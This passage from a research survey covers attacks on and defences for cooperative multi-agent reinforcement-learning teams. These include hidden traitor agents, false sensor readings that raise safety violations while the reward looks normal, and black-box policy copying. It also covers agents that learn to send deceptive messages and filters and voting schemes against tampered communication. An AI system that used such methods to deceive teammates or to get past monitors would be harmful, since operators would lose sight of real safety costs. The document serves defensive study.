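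| Possibility | At the start | After one retreat | After two retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hostile | 50% | 26.7% | 5.6% |
| A is hostile (same for B and C) | 12.5% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| D is hostile | 12.5% | 53.3% | 90.1% |

If D attacks at the second opportunity instead, the figure falls back to about 20%. A traitor can therefore lower suspicion by cooperating for a while, though it does no harm while it cooperates.

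(This leaves out what a marine knows about itself. It also assumes that everyone knows how a hostile marine behaves.)

Each agent then picks its actions to do as well as possible on average over its belief, assuming that any traitor does its worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{belief}}\Bigl[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi)\Bigr]$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the team's expected reward, $\pi$ is the honest agents' policy and $\hat\pi$ is the traitor's. Deployed agents don't have the other agents' policies, so they can't apply Bayes' rule exactly. Li and colleagues instead train a network with memory to estimate the belief from past observations. They train the network on games in which the true types are known.

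They proved that, in the long run, this policy does at least as well against the worst traitor as one that never updates its initial beliefs. The proof relies on the beliefs converging to the truth, which may take longer than a StarCraft battle. The other agents also can't identify a traitor from its behavior while it acts exactly like an honest agent.

The results are encouraging. Li and colleagues froze each team and trained new, adaptive attackers against it, taking over each agent in turn. The battle was also better designed than the one on 3m, since the three honest marines still faced only three enemies. The belief-based team came close to the highest possible score and did about as well as a version told which agent was the traitor. Averaged over many kinds of disturbance, its reward in StarCraft was about 25% higher than the other methods' reward. All of this assumes at most one traitor,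 and the attackers used ordinary PPO instead of the steering attack.

### Learning while the attack goes on

Teams that are already deployed may have to learn under attack. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (August 2026), Sun and Wang worked out what is possible in that case. In their model, a central planner announces an action for every agent. An unknown, fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and may secretly replace its own actions. The planner sees the reward and the next state, but not which actions the agents took.

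Let $W(\pi)$ be the reward that a policy guarantees against the worst possible interference, and $v^*$ the best guarantee any policy can give. If the planner uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ and can expect reward $m_k$ under the attack it actually faces, its total shortfall in security over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[v^* - W(\pi_k)\bigr] = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[v^* - m_k\bigr] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[m_k - W(\pi_k)\bigr]$$

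The first sum on the right is how far the planner's results fall short of the best guarantee. Sun and Wang proved that a learner can keep this shortfall to order $H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithms, over $K$ episodes with $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ joint actions. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows.

The second sum is how much more damage the attacker could have done, and no learner can control it. A simple example in the spirit of their proof shows why. Two plans each give a reward of 1 when nobody interferes. In one world, the attacker could reduce the first plan's reward to 0, and in the other, it could do this to the second plan. If the attacker never interferes, the learner sees the same results in both worlds, so in at least one of them it will use the vulnerable plan at least half the time. A good record under attack is therefore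 not evidence of security, because the attacker may have done less damage than it could.

The positive result is also far from practical use. With the constants included, even a game with ten steps, ten states and four joint actions would need about 80 billion episodes before the bound gave any guarantee. The method also assumes that a hard optimisation problem can be solved in every episode.

A team gains nothing by randomising its plan if traitors see the plan before they act, but randomising can be essential if they don't. This finding could be useful sooner than others, as a reason to keep a team's plans hidden until the agents carry them out.

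### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

A team may perform well during an attack and still be unable to recover afterwards. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured robustness and resilience separately in 82,620 experiments, across 18 tasks involving simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They define robustness as the reward a team earns during a disturbance, and resilience as the reward it earns once the disturbance has stopped, starting from the state the disturbance left behind.

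The disturbances, which included altered sensor readings and hostile actions, affected either one agent strongly or all agents mildly. When the disturbance was mild, teams that cooperated better were also more robust and more resilient. This link weakened as the disturbance grew, so a high score in normal operation is poor evidence of how a team will cope with a serious attack. Robustness also did not carry over from one type of disturbance to another. A team that withstood disturbed actions in all its agents could fail when a single agent received noisy observations.

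Ordinary training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. Giving all agents the same network weights could make teams less robust. This fits the hypothesis about shared weights in the survey by Standen and colleagues, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Stopping training early and letting the critic learn faster both helped. Combining the better settings raised robustness by 35% on average and resilience by 60%, and also improved normal performance. The same settings improved methods designed to be robust, so some published comparisons between defences may partly reflect how well each was tuned.

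### Coordination failures with nobody hostile

Teams also fail without any interference. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one that occurs because agents make incompatible choices, even though each picks the action it values most. Searching for such failures takes a lot of computation because the number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

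The testing method DisQ relies on the agents sharing a reward, which means they should roughly agree on how well things will go. If one agent's best action has an estimated value of 100 and another's only 20, at least one estimate is wrong. DisQ computes this gap for a possible starting position and runs the test only if the gap exceeds a threshold. The check takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation. In most set-ups across four simple environments, DisQ found more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising tests).

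Gross and colleagues check only the starting position, so they miss disagreements that develop later. Their method also requires each agent to have its own value estimates, so it doesn't work with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO. Agreement doesn't show that a team is safe, because the honest agents may all be equally wrong about a teammate that has just turned hostile.

### The cost of suspicion

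A team that guards against traitors may do worse when there aren't any. Suppose a bold plan earns 10 points if everyone is honest and 0 if marine D is hostile, while a cautious plan earns 7 either way. A team that maximises its guaranteed reward always picks the cautious plan, so it gives up 3 points in every honest game. A team that estimates the probability that D is hostile picks the bold plan whenever that probability is below 30%. In the earlier example, this team would switch to the cautious plan after D's first retreat and return to the bold one once D has attacked.

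In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, some defenses made the team win less often when there was no attack. The undefended team won 98.7% of battles, compared with 92.5% for RARL, 94.7% for RAP and 99.4% for WALL. On one map, RARL and RAP both fell to about 84%, with large differences between training runs. WALL does not seem to have reduced performance, but the undefended team was already winning almost every battle, and on maps this easy a team could become noticeably more cautious and still win.

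The belief-based method also matched an undefended MAPPO team when everyone was honest, partly because Li and colleagues kept only versions that became more robust during training without losing any cooperative reward. The four honest marines also outnumbered their three enemies. An older method, which assumes that every teammate may act against the team, showed the tradeoff between robustness and cooperation more clearly. When Li and colleagues set its assumed interference too high, the team couldn't learn to cooperate at all, so they had to lower it.

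Expelling a suspect is riskier than being careful around it. Liu and colleagues point out that an honest agent may behave oddly because it sees only part of the situation, and a team that removes such an agent helps the attacker by losing a useful member. In the worked example, an honest marine retreats 10% of the time, and a single retreat makes it the main suspect.

That result depends on the assumption that half of all games contain a traitor. The belief network learns from games with this proportion, so it will overestimate the probability that a teammate is hostile wherever traitors are rare. If only 1% of games had a traitor, the probability that D is hostile would rise to only 2% after its first retreat, 14% after the second and 56% after the third. Honest teammates would then be much less likely to be wrongly suspected, but a real traitor would have more time to do damage.

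## False sensor readings in teams trained to respect safety limits

An attacker can disrupt a team by altering what one member observes, without controlling that member directly. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a StarCraft team of five units trained with QMIX. Altering a single unit's observations cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

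The attacker first uses reinforcement learning to find which action by the chosen unit would hurt the team most in each situation, then searches for a small change to the unit's observation that makes it choose that action. Each observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average. Finding the most harmful action matters because many wrong actions do little harm. When the researchers used a standard method designed only to make the unit choose wrongly, the team still won 28.7% of its battles, compared with 3.4% when the unit acted at random.

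Robots and vehicles usually have to respect safety limits while doing their tasks, and an attack can make a team break those limits even if it was trained to respect them. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong attacked teams trained in this way. The attacks made the teams break their safety limits more often, but the teams did their tasks as well as before.

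### Safety cost as a separate quantity

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with two additions. Each agent $i$ has a cost function $C^i$, which gives the safety cost of every joint action in every state, and a threshold $c^i$. The team maximises its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right] \le c^i \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action.

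Zhu and colleagues used three simulated tasks:

- Six agents control two robot hands that must turn objects around. The cost is 1 for each step in which a particular finger moves beyond its permitted range.
- Six agents control the joints of a running robot. The cost is 1 for each step in which the robot is too close to a moving obstacle.
- Six vehicles cross an intersection without traffic lights. The cost rises as nearby vehicles get closer to colliding.

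Many training methods enforce the threshold by putting a price $\lambda$ on safety cost. They subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, and adjust the price as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - \text{threshold})\bigr)$$

If the cost threshold is 10, the measured cost is 15 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the penalty weight rises by 0.5. It falls when the measured cost is below 10. The team learns to give up some reward to keep its average cost down. This doesn't guarantee safety at every step, and training measures the cost only when the agents receive true sensor readings.

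### How the attacker chooses false readings

The attacker in this study has white-box access. It can alter the observations of only $m$ agents, which the researchers picked at random, and can change each number in an observation by at most $\epsilon$. It tries to raise the team's total safety cost without lowering the reward.

The other agents may partly undo the harm. If a false reading sends one vehicle into the intersection too early, for example, the others may brake. Zhu and colleagues call this "cooperative resistance". Their MinMax attack therefore looks for actions that would still be dangerous after the best response from the unaffected agents:

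$$\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}^{\star} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}}\ \min_{\nu}\ Q\bigl(s,\ \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}},\ \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{U}} + \nu\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}$ stands for the compromised agents' actions, $\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{U}}$ for the other agents' normal actions, and $\nu$ for the small adjustments those other agents could make. The critic $Q$ in this case predicts the future safety cost.

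Suppose, with invented numbers, that swerving would raise the predicted cost by 10 if the other vehicles didn't react and by 3 if they did. Accelerating would raise it by 7 if they didn't react and by 5 if they did. An attacker that ignores these reactions picks swerving, and one that uses the max-min rule picks accelerating.

Once the attacker has a target action for each compromised agent, it searches for false readings within the limit $\epsilon$ that bring the agent's action as close as possible to that target.

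This version is called MinMax-C. A second version, MinMax-R, uses the reward critic instead. MinMax-R can still cause harm because the most rewarding actions are often close to the safety limit. For example, a robot that runs faster may earn more reward but pass closer to an obstacle.

### How the possible harm grows

Zhu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the safety cost that false readings can add when they last for one step:

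$$\text{added cost} \le 2\,m^2\,\epsilon\,L\,c\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$L$ is how sharply an agent's action probabilities can change with its readings, $c$ limits how much one agent can affect the cost, and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The number of compromised agents $m$ enters twice because each additional one makes the joint action more likely to change and increases the harm that such a change can do. Larger alterations to the readings make a change more likely but not more harmful.

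If the attack lasts for a whole episode, the false readings also lead the team into situations it would normally avoid. This multiplies the bound by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma\, m\,\epsilon\, L}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and $p$ becomes its highest value over all states. The table shows what doubling each quantity does to the bound on added cost. The last column is an example that starts from $m = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 1$.

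| Change | One-step bound | Whole-episode bound |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations twice as large | × 2 | × 2.9 |
| Twice as many compromised agents | × 4 | × 5.9 |
| Both | × 8 | × 19.4 |

So the bound grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ only for a single step, or approximately when $\epsilon$ is very small. In both columns, though, the number of compromised agents matters more.

The actual harm grew more slowly than the bound. On the hand task, MinMax-C added 6.0 to one team's cost when it compromised one agent, 11.6 with two and 19.1 with three. Growth with the square of the number of compromised agents would have added 6, 24 and 54. The increases for the other three teams were also smaller than this rate of growth would have given.

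Larger alterations didn't always do more harm either. With two or three compromised agents, the attack on the same team was strongest at around $\epsilon = 0.06$. But an attacker allowed to make larger alterations can still make smaller ones, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as $\epsilon$ grows. The search must therefore have missed better attacks at larger $\epsilon$, and the experiments probably understate the danger.

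### More violations at a normal reward

Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained with four methods and compared MinMax with four simpler attacks. One adds random noise, and another changes the agents' actions as much as possible. Max-Cost and Max-Reward use the same critics as MinMax but ignore how the other agents will respond. The table gives the safety cost on the hand task with three of the six agents compromised and $\epsilon = 0.06$, with the reward in brackets:

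| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Max-Cost | MinMax-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 (526) | 128.8 (497) | 122.6 (528) | 129.8 (538) |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 (619) | 0.0 (597) | 18.6 (624) | 21.4 (627) |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 (633) | 8.1 (610) | 20.8 (630) | 26.3 (635) |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 (543) | 46.9 (502) | 42.2 (547) | 46.8 (552) |

Under MinMax-C, every team's safety cost rose and no team's reward fell, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. MinMax-R increased the HASAC-Lag team's reward from 543 to 586 while nearly doubling its safety cost, to 50.1. The likely reason is that these teams had learned to give up reward for safety, and the attack made them do the opposite.

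Random noise did as much harm to two of the teams as the targeted attack, MinMax-C, but it also lowered their rewards by 5% to 8%. Against those teams, the main advantage of MinMax-C was that it was harder to notice.

Most of the harm comes from using the critics to choose the false readings, and anticipating the other agents' responses adds only modestly to it. In 24 comparisons, MinMax raised the average cost by 0.5 to 9.6 points more than the corresponding simpler attack did, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in seven of them.

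Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety training itself can make a team more vulnerable, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable. This is plausible, but they didn't attack comparable teams trained without safety limits, so the experiments can't show whether it is true.

The attacker must also know the full state, the policies and the critics, and a deployed team doesn't use its critics. Computing the false readings took about 0.6 seconds per step on the hand task, which would be too slow against a real hand that adjusts its fingers many times a second.

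### Attacks without access to the network

An attacker who can't see inside a policy may be able to copy it. In policy extraction, the attacker records what the agents observe and do, and trains a substitute network to imitate them. The attacker can then use white-box methods on the substitute to find false readings, which often work against the original policy too.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, trained a substitute network for each agent. A second network learned to tell the substitute's actions from the real agent's, and the substitute improved until the two were hard to distinguish. The attacker also trained a policy to choose which agent to deceive and which action to provoke at each step.

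In a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight marines, this attack reduced the win rate from 100% to 0%. Lin and colleagues' attack, which always targets the same agent, left it at 32%. The new attack also cut the win rate of a team trained with ROMANCE, the defence against hostile teammates, from 94% to 0%.

Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, but the attacker can control the agents' actions while it prepares, and it learns from the full state and the team's reward. An attacker could do this with a copy of the system or a good simulator, but not with only a tapped sensor feed.

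The attacks by Andam and colleagues require less information. One of them, Misalign, uses only the agents' observations. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then searches for small changes to the observations that make the prediction as wrong as possible, so that the agents' observations are no longer consistent with one another.

Their second attack, Hadamard, doesn't read the observations at all. It pushes the agents' readings in perpendicular directions. With four agents and four readings each, it could add $\epsilon$ times these rows:

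$$(+1,+1,+1,+1),\quad (+1,-1,+1,-1),\quad (+1,+1,-1,-1),\quad (+1,-1,-1,+1)$$

Any two rows agree in two places and disagree in the other two. In 6 of 10 tasks where agents gather food on a grid, at least one of the two attacks matched or outperformed an attack based on policy extraction. The Hadamard attack was weaker in StarCraft, where it was barely better than random noise on three of the six maps.

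Both studies measured how badly the team did its task, so they don't show whether a black-box attacker could cause safety violations at a normal reward. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, achieved something close to this with single agents. Their attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and builds three models:

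1. It trains its own agent on the same task and a network that learns to distinguish the states this agent visits from those in the recordings. The network's score serves as a guess at what the safe controller avoids.
2. It penalises its agent for visiting states with high scores, and repeats the process. The resulting agent becomes the substitute policy.
3. It trains another network on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.

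The attacker looks for a false reading that would lead the substitute towards a state with a high score, then sends that reading to the real controller. It never queries the controller or learns the actual safety rule. The attack caused more safety cost than other attacks with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions, and in seven of those it also beat attacks that used the victim's own critics.

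This makes the white-box assumption less reassuring, because an attacker could use recordings published to help others train safe robots. The attacker would still need a suitable training environment and live access to the sensor readings. Attacking a team would also mean dealing with the other agents' responses, which Fan and colleagues didn't study.

### Training agents to ignore small changes

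One way to reduce the harm is to lower $L$ in the bound, so that an agent's actions depend less on small changes in its readings. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tried this with four simulated robots that had to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid. The robots shared one policy, and each saw only a 5-by-5 window around itself. After ordinary training with PPO, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals without interference, but only 2.5% did under the worst of 21 kinds of interference.

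Ahmed first used adversarial training, altering about 30% of the training observations to fool a frozen copy of the original policy. Ahmed also used state-adversarial regularisation, which penalised the policy if its action probabilities changed much under the worst small alteration the training could find. Ahmed then kept the version that performed best under attack, rather than the one that performed best without attacks.

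The second method adds smoothing. The training program adds random noise to an observation several times and checks how often the policy still prefers the same action. Consider a "smoothed" policy that always takes the action most common under such noise. If that action comes up with probability $p_A$, greater than one half, no alteration smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the smoothed policy's choice. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a probability of 90% gives $R = 0.128$ and a probability of 99% gives 0.233. Training penalises the policy when this margin is too small.

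| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing during training | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing added afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% |

The combined method reduced normal performance only slightly, from 95.8% to 95.0%, a difference of one robot out of the 120 in each test.

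Adding smoothing after training failed badly. Ahmed trained a new policy to imitate the finished one under noise, using situations that the finished policy had visited. Once the new policy ran on its own, it reached situations that weren't in its training data. Yet it had the largest average $R$ of all the policies, 0.207, so a good score on this measure doesn't mean that a policy works.

The guarantee also covers only alterations much smaller than those the attacks make. It holds for alterations of length up to $R$, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The average $R$ for the best policy was 0.141. Each observation has 75 numbers, so an attacker that changes all of them by 0.2 makes an alteration of length $0.2\sqrt{75} \approx 1.73$. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, and using it cut normal success to about 65%.

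The attacks in these tests may have been weak. A one-step search reduced the undefended robots' success to 2.5% at $\epsilon = 0.2$, while a ten-step search from five starting points left it at 72.5% at the same $\epsilon$. A more thorough search should do at least as much harm, so the tests probably missed the worst alterations. The attacks were also designed only to change each robot's action, whereas Lin and colleagues looked for the action that would hurt the team most. It is also unclear whether the method works for larger teams.

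Ahmed measured task success, not safety cost, but Fan and colleagues tested related defences on safety. State-adversarial regularisation reduced the safety cost of their attack on single agents, while the adversarial training they tried gave inconsistent protection. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the regularisation to teams with safety limits but haven't tested it.

### Monitoring the safety cost

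Zhu and colleagues also suggest monitoring safety cost alongside reward. A monitor could compare the cost the critic predicts with the cost that actually occurs, or raise an alarm when the cost goes up and the reward doesn't change. They didn't test this either, but their results suggest how well it might work. The MAPPO-Lag team normally had no violations on the hand task, so even a few would be suspicious. The MACPO team normally had a cost of 66. Under attack, its cost averaged 130 but varied by about 40 either way, so a single attacked episode could look fairly normal.

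The monitor would need measurements the attacker can't alter. If it calculates the distance to an obstacle from the same false readings the agent receives, it may record no violation. It also detects harm only after the cost has risen, too late to prevent a first collision.

Monitoring the agents' actions could give an earlier warning, but it isn't reliable. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that predicts what each agent should do and flags unlikely actions. Against their attack, its F1 score was between 0.36 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the detector catches.

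A team could also check its members' readings against one another. The network in the Misalign attack predicts what one agent should see from what its teammates see, and a defender could use a similar network to flag readings that don't match its predictions. Misalign should be easy to catch this way because it makes the readings as inconsistent as possible. But an attacker who knew about the check could choose false readings that pass it, and Andam and colleagues didn't test any defences.

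## False messages between cooperating agents

Teammates can check one another's readings only if they communicate, but every message is another input that an attacker can falsify. An agent whose own sensors work may still act on a false message. It often can't check the message for signs of tampering, because in many teams the agents develop their own way of encoding messages during training and nobody knows exactly what the messages mean.

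### How agents learn a code

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a channel but no language. At each step, an agent chose a message as well as an action. Messages had no direct effect on the environment or the reward, so a message was useful only if a teammate learned to respond to it in a way that helped the team. The study compared two ways of learning this:

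- RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning) treats the message as a second action. The agent picks it from a small fixed set and learns which one to send by Q-learning.
- DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) connects the sender's network directly to the receiver's during training, so messages can be any real numbers. The training program calculates how a small change to the message would have affected the receiver's error, and adjusts the sender's network to reduce it. After training, the agents round each number to one of two values.

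Other systems, such as CommNet, go on exchanging lists of real numbers after training. The agents develop their own code for these numbers based on what raises the team's reward, and another training run may produce a different code. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes learned codes as often brittle and hard to debug or trust.

### Lies that nobody asked for

An agent can learn to send false messages without any instruction to deceive. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with the selfish agent described earlier, which took one member's place in a team with frozen policies. In two tasks on a grid, six agents earned reward for entering cells that nobody had visited yet. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without getting in one another's way. The table gives average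 returns, with the team's per-agent figure first and the selfish agent's second:

| Task | Team alone | Selfish agent can't send messages | Selfish agent can send messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a map | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Cover half a map | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reach goals | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

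The selfish agent's return more than doubled in every task when it could send messages. This ability made no difference in a further test where the agents weren't competing for the same cells, so the deception seems to come from competition over something scarce.

Retraining the team restored most of its performance and left the selfish agent worse off than when it couldn't send messages. But Blumenkamp and Prorok didn't train both sides together, which they left for later work, so this result doesn't show whether the selfish agent could have found new lies.

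Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an "interpreter" network to reconstruct what a cooperative agent had observed from the message it sent. When they applied it to the selfish agent's messages, it produced a false picture of that agent's surroundings. So someone who can record agents' observations along with their messages can sometimes read a learned code. Recognising a lie is harder, because it also requires knowing what the sender really saw. Blumenkamp and Prorok could get this from their simulator, but a teammate in the field can't.

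Designers can instead make messages readable from the start, although a readable message can still be false. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) assign a fixed random vector to every object, attribute and value. To report that enemy 2 has 40% health, an agent combines the vectors for "enemy 2", "health" and "40%" using reversible multiplication, then adds the result to its other encoded facts. Anyone with the list of vectors can reverse the operation and look up the closest value. The method did better than existing ones when the researchers added noise to the channel.

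### Shared perception between vehicles

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied simulated self-driving vehicles that pooled their laser scanner data so that each could detect objects hidden from its own view. This perception task involved no reinforcement learning, but the messages were the same kind of learned vectors. Each vehicle processed its scan with the first part of a neural network and broadcast the intermediate result, a grid of numbers called a feature map. The receiver combined the maps and drew boxes around the objects it detected.

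The attacker was one of the vehicles. It had white-box access to the network and could change each number in its feature map by at most 0.1. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the system misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The last column is for a version that combines messages with a median instead of a mean:

| Vehicles, including the attacker | No attack | Attack | Attack, with median |
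|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

Random noise of the same size did no harm. The attack weakened with more honest vehicles, because each message then had less influence on the result. Three attackers working together in a group of six still cut the score to 35.1. The median limits the effect of one extreme value but discards information. With six vehicles, the score without an attack fell from 92.9 to 90.8.

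Adversarial training worked much better. With two vehicles, it raised the score under attack to 83.4, slightly above the undefended system's normal score. The results depended on the number of attackers used in training. In a group of four, a network trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one but 75.3 against three, while a network trained against three scored 88.5 against three.

A learned code gives some protection against outsiders who don't know it. When the attacker prepared its message on its own copy of the system, the score with two vehicles fell only from 82.2 to 81.3, because the copy had learned a different code. The attacker then intercepted real messages and trained its copy to produce similar ones. This lowered the score to 72.5, still a much smaller effect than that of the white-box attack.

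### Detecting and repairing bad messages

A team could also try to filter out false messages. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, first trained an attacker that controlled one agent's outgoing messages. Unlike the hostile teammates that ran away from battles, this agent kept choosing its own actions, so its behaviour revealed little about the attack. The attacker learned to lower the team's reward and was penalised for changing the original message too much. In two versions of a hunting game, it cut a CommNet team's return by 40% and 33%. The random changes it made to messages at the start of its training had done no obvious damage.

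The filter consists of a detector, which estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a "reconstructor", which tries to restore the messages the detector flags. Both learn from examples where the true message is known. The filter returned the hunting team's return to near normal. In an easy traffic task with a different communication method, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and rose to 96.4% with the filter.

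Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. The hunting team's return fell again, by about 30% and 20%. This is the same pattern as in the Go experiments.

They responded by using PSRO to train a growing population of attackers and filters against one another. This raised the team's expected return by 2% to 11% compared with a single filter, a modest but consistent improvement across the six main tests.

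### Choosing which message to alter, and when

*Finding the Weakest Link*, a May 2026 paper by Standen and colleagues, examines how much damage an attacker could do by targeting the most vulnerable message, which attackers in the studies above didn't look for. The attacker has white-box access and intercepts messages to a single victim. It can move each message by a straight-line distance of at most 1.

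The method relies on gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in the input would affect some quantity $L$. For the message $m_{ij}$ from agent $j$ to agent $i$, the attacker computes

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|$$

where $k$ runs over the numbers in the message. It then makes three choices:

1. For each agent, it picks the incoming messages with the highest $P_{ij}$.
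2. It picks as its victim the agent whose selected messages have the highest total.
3. It attacks only if that total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an agent receives messages from A, B and C with gradients of (0.2, −0.1), (−0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0). Their scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. An attacker that alters one message picks B's, which has the highest score, and attacks at this step if the threshold is 0.8.

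The attacker's choice of $L$ matters a great deal. With the usual "untargeted" choice, the attacker only tries to change the victim's action, and many wrong actions do little harm. Standen and colleagues propose a "maximum" version, which pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst, and a "weighted" version, which favours each action in proportion to how badly the victim rates it.

They tested five environments: a navigation task, two hunting games with three predators, and two traffic games with up to 5 and 20 cars. The agents either shared their observations directly or used RIAL. The baselines were six existing rules for timing attacks on single agents, which the researchers also used to pick the victim. These attacked random messages with the untargeted $L$. The table shows average collisions per episode in the larger traffic game, where cars that shared their observations normally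 had 0.14:

| Attack | About 25% of steps | About 50% | About 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 11.9 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| Weighted | 13.6 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Baseline: big gap between best and worst action | 8.1 | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| Baseline: ratio of best to worst action's value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last baseline changed the victim's action every time it attacked but caused almost no collisions. It evidently attacked when it made little difference whether the victim stopped or went. An attack's success rate can therefore be a poor measure of the harm it does.

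Most of the gain in this game came from the new choices of $L$, which also determine the timing and the victim. At the lowest attack rate, the team's reward was −28 without an attack, −31 with ranked messages and the untargeted version, and −170 with ranked messages and the weighted version. It was −164 with randomly picked messages and the weighted version, so ranking added little.

The gradients may explain why. In a game with two actions, let $p$ be the probability of the victim's preferred action when its value estimates are converted to probabilities. The untargeted gradient is proportional to $1-p$ and the weighted one to $p$. The untargeted version therefore picks moments when the victim is nearly indifferent, while the weighted version picks moments when the victim is sure, which are more likely to matter.

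Ranking helped more in the hunting game with diagonal moves, where it lowered the reward from 20.8 to 17.1 with the weighted version at the highest attack rate. The reward without an attack was 35.6. Ranked selection matched or beat random selection in 29 of 30 scenarios. The full set of methods improved on the baselines in about half of the scenarios.

Teams using RIAL were much harder to disrupt. In the larger traffic game, the weighted attack raised collisions only from 0.16 to 0.19, and the worst baseline reached 0.67. The limit on the attacker may explain this more than RIAL itself does. Each RIAL message was a pair of numbers, both either 1 or −1, so any two valid messages are at least 2 apart, and an attacker limited to a distance of 1 can't turn one into another. Standen and colleagues point out that rounding each received message to the nearest valid one would remove small changes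 but wouldn't stop an attacker who replaces the whole message. They didn't test either case.

None of the agents had any defence, but some attacks improved their performance. In the navigation task with shared observations, attacking a quarter of the steps raised the team's reward from 1.56 to about 2. The agents' original policies were evidently not very good, so changing an action sometimes helped.

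### Voting over small sets of messages

A defence can work without identifying which messages are false. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) train an agent to act on a random subset of $k$ messages at each step. After deployment, the agent computes an action for every subset of that size. It then takes the most common action or, if actions are continuous quantities such as speed, the median.

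Suppose an agent receives nine messages and uses subsets of two. There are $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ subsets. If two messages are false, $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ subsets contain no false messages, and the remaining 15 contain at least one. If three are false, only $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ subsets contain no false messages.

For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be clean:

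$$\binom{n-c}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of messages and $c$ the number of false ones. Two false messages satisfy this, since 21 is more than 18, and three don't. The median then lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets suggest, whatever the false messages contain.

For a vote between separate actions, a clean majority isn't enough. The 21 clean subsets might split 8, 7 and 6 between three reasonable actions, while the other 15 all vote for a disastrous one, which wins. The condition is instead that the winner must have more votes than there are tainted subsets:

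$$u_{\max} > \binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-c}{k}$$

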